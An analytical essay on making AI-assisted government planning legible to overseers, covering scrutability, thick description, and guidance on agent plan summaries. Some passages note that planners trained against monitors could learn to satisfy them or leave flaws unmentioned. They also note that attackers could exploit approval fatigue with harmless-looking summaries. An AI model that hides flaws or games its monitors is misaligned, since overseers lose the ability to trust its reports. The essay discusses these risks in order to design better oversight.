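Governments have struggled to supervise human experts for more than a century. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, calls this the "capability-accountability trap". New technology forces governments to rely on specialists, but the courts, legislators and public meant to supervise them can't follow their work. Caputo quotes US Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens, who said of a technical dispute over emissions, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

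American law responded by requiring agencies to keep records and give reasons, and these requirements have accumulated. A recent revision of the air quality standard for fine particles changed one number. It took three years and drew 700,000 comments, and its preamble ran to 200 pages, although the law calls for a "concise general statement". Most citizens would understand such a decision at least as well from one good page as from all of this material.

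Caputo nevertheless thinks AI offers a solution, because the technology that makes government more complex can also help people understand it. He uses "scrutability" to mean how well outsiders can understand the state, roughly the inverse of Scott's legibility. AI systems could explain technical material and identify the assumptions behind a decision, and a court or a citizen could use them to search a huge record with little effort. To keep the agencies' own AI systems open to inspection, he proposes that each agency document how it tested and monitored them. A sufficiently important change to a model would require a new legal process, and judges would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly.

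The best reply to the pessimists is that an overseer only has to find a plan's weak point, not follow everything the planner did, and an AI reader can search 200 pages for it without getting tired. Whether this is enough depends on how good the readers are compared with the planners. In AgentMonBench, AI readers miss much of what users later object to, although the software that sorts evidence for them may also improve.

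The pessimists can answer that a planner and its overseer may overlook the same facts. In the experiment on medical abstracts, the 13 models dropped similar facts first when they shortened a text. If an agency and a court both use language models that do this, the court may miss what the agency left out. Developers might also train planners against their monitors, which would select for plans that satisfy monitors as well as people. A different kind of check, such as software that counts how many records went into an analysis, would protect against both problems.

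### Whether AI can make local knowledge legible

Other researchers think AI will narrow the gap by letting planners take in far more about the places they plan for. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* contrasts thin description, such as a number that means the same everywhere, with what the anthropologist Clifford Geertz called thick description, which gives enough context to explain what people's actions mean to them. For instance, a music service can record which songs a listener skips, but not whether the music is for work or a party.

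Large organizations have relied on thin descriptions because only trained people could write and interpret thick ones. Language models can now do part of this work. A ministry could ask every household an open question about its land and use a model to read all the answers, whereas earlier officials had to offer a few boxes to tick. Remaining difficulties include preserving context, keeping different interpretations separate, and allowing for meanings that change over time.

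The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig take up Hayek's argument in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). An AI system could read millions of letters from people like Hayek's shipper before the ship sails. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that when firms can record knowledge once kept in people's heads, and can process much more of it centrally, they have less reason to leave decisions to the "man on the spot". Control and ownership might then become more concentrated.

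Collecting local knowledge alarms Scott's readers because Soviet officials wanted to know where the grain was so that they could take it. A shipper who makes his living from what he knows may not want to share it with a competitor. People will share local knowledge more honestly if they won't lose their land or job by doing so, and a language model can't guarantee that.

Pandey and Saxena doubt that better records of what people think would help them much. Drawing on the philosopher Kelly Oliver, they distinguish testimony, such as preferences and concerns that an agency can file under a theme, from witnessing, in which people describe deep harms that fit no official category. They argue that refining the measurements only makes agencies better at filtering out witnessing. Oakland gave residents one of the strongest legal roles in the United States in approving police surveillance technology,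 but its organizers immediately recognized the exception for "exigent circumstances" as a way around that role.

Supporters of AI can reply that much of this filtering happened because too few people were available to read the comments. An official with a thousand comments has to sort them into categories, and a demand to abandon the whole project may be listed as one of many "concerns". A model that keeps every original comment could show a minister that 300 people made this demand and let her read any of their comments. This would help keep objections from being left out, but it wouldn't help where an agency records objections and ignores them, as in Detroit.

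Tacit knowledge also limits what a model can learn from people's accounts. A model can read what the herders say about frost, but it learns little from people who can't describe a skill, like Polanyi's cyclist, or who have overlooked a factor, like the seaweed farmers. Sensors and video may recover some of what these accounts leave out, but using them is closer to running an experiment than to reading documents.

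The two positions are partly compatible because they concern different stages. AI may well help a planner learn about the frost while making it harder for an approver to learn what the planner did about it. If a ministry bases its plan on interviews with 10,000 farmers instead of a table of ten averages, its planners will know more. But the minister may still get only two pages, which will leave out more of what the planners know. The added knowledge reaches the minister only if those pages cite the interviews and somebody checks the citations.

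### Guidance on plan summaries

In May 2026, AI companies, scientists and government institutes met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. They also drew up ten principles for managing AI agents. One was legibility, meaning how well people can understand an agent's plan, choice of tools and reasoning.

The guidance advises developers to supplement a plan summary with a record of which tools the agent used and what those tools returned, and with signs of whether the agent followed the rules, at every stage of the work. The organization that deploys the agent should decide which consequential choices to bring to the user's attention as they happen. For the farm survey, the official would have seen the step "clean the data" next to a record showing that the step had removed 200 of the 1,000 farms.

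Whether an AI system needs approval for an action should depend on how risky the action is and whether anyone can reverse it. If it asks about every action, people begin to approve requests without reading them. Attackers might try to cause this fatigue, or present a harmless-looking summary to someone inclined to trust it. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that experienced users let its agents proceed automatically more often than newcomers did but also interrupted them more often, so experience doesn't simply make people careless.

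These recommendations rest mainly on what companies already do and what experts consider sensible, not on experiments comparing different kinds of plan summary. They cover agents that malfunction or that people misuse, but explicitly exclude agents that work as built but pursue the wrong goals. A planner that has learned to leave flaws unmentioned because reviewers reward it for doing so might be among those excluded.

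The advice to flag consequential choices is the hardest to follow, since AgentMonBench suggests that current models are poor at recognizing them. Flagging by type of action is cruder but doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Requiring the agent to report every deletion, with the number of records and where they came from, would have revealed that the hill farms' records had been deleted, even if the agent thought them unimportant.
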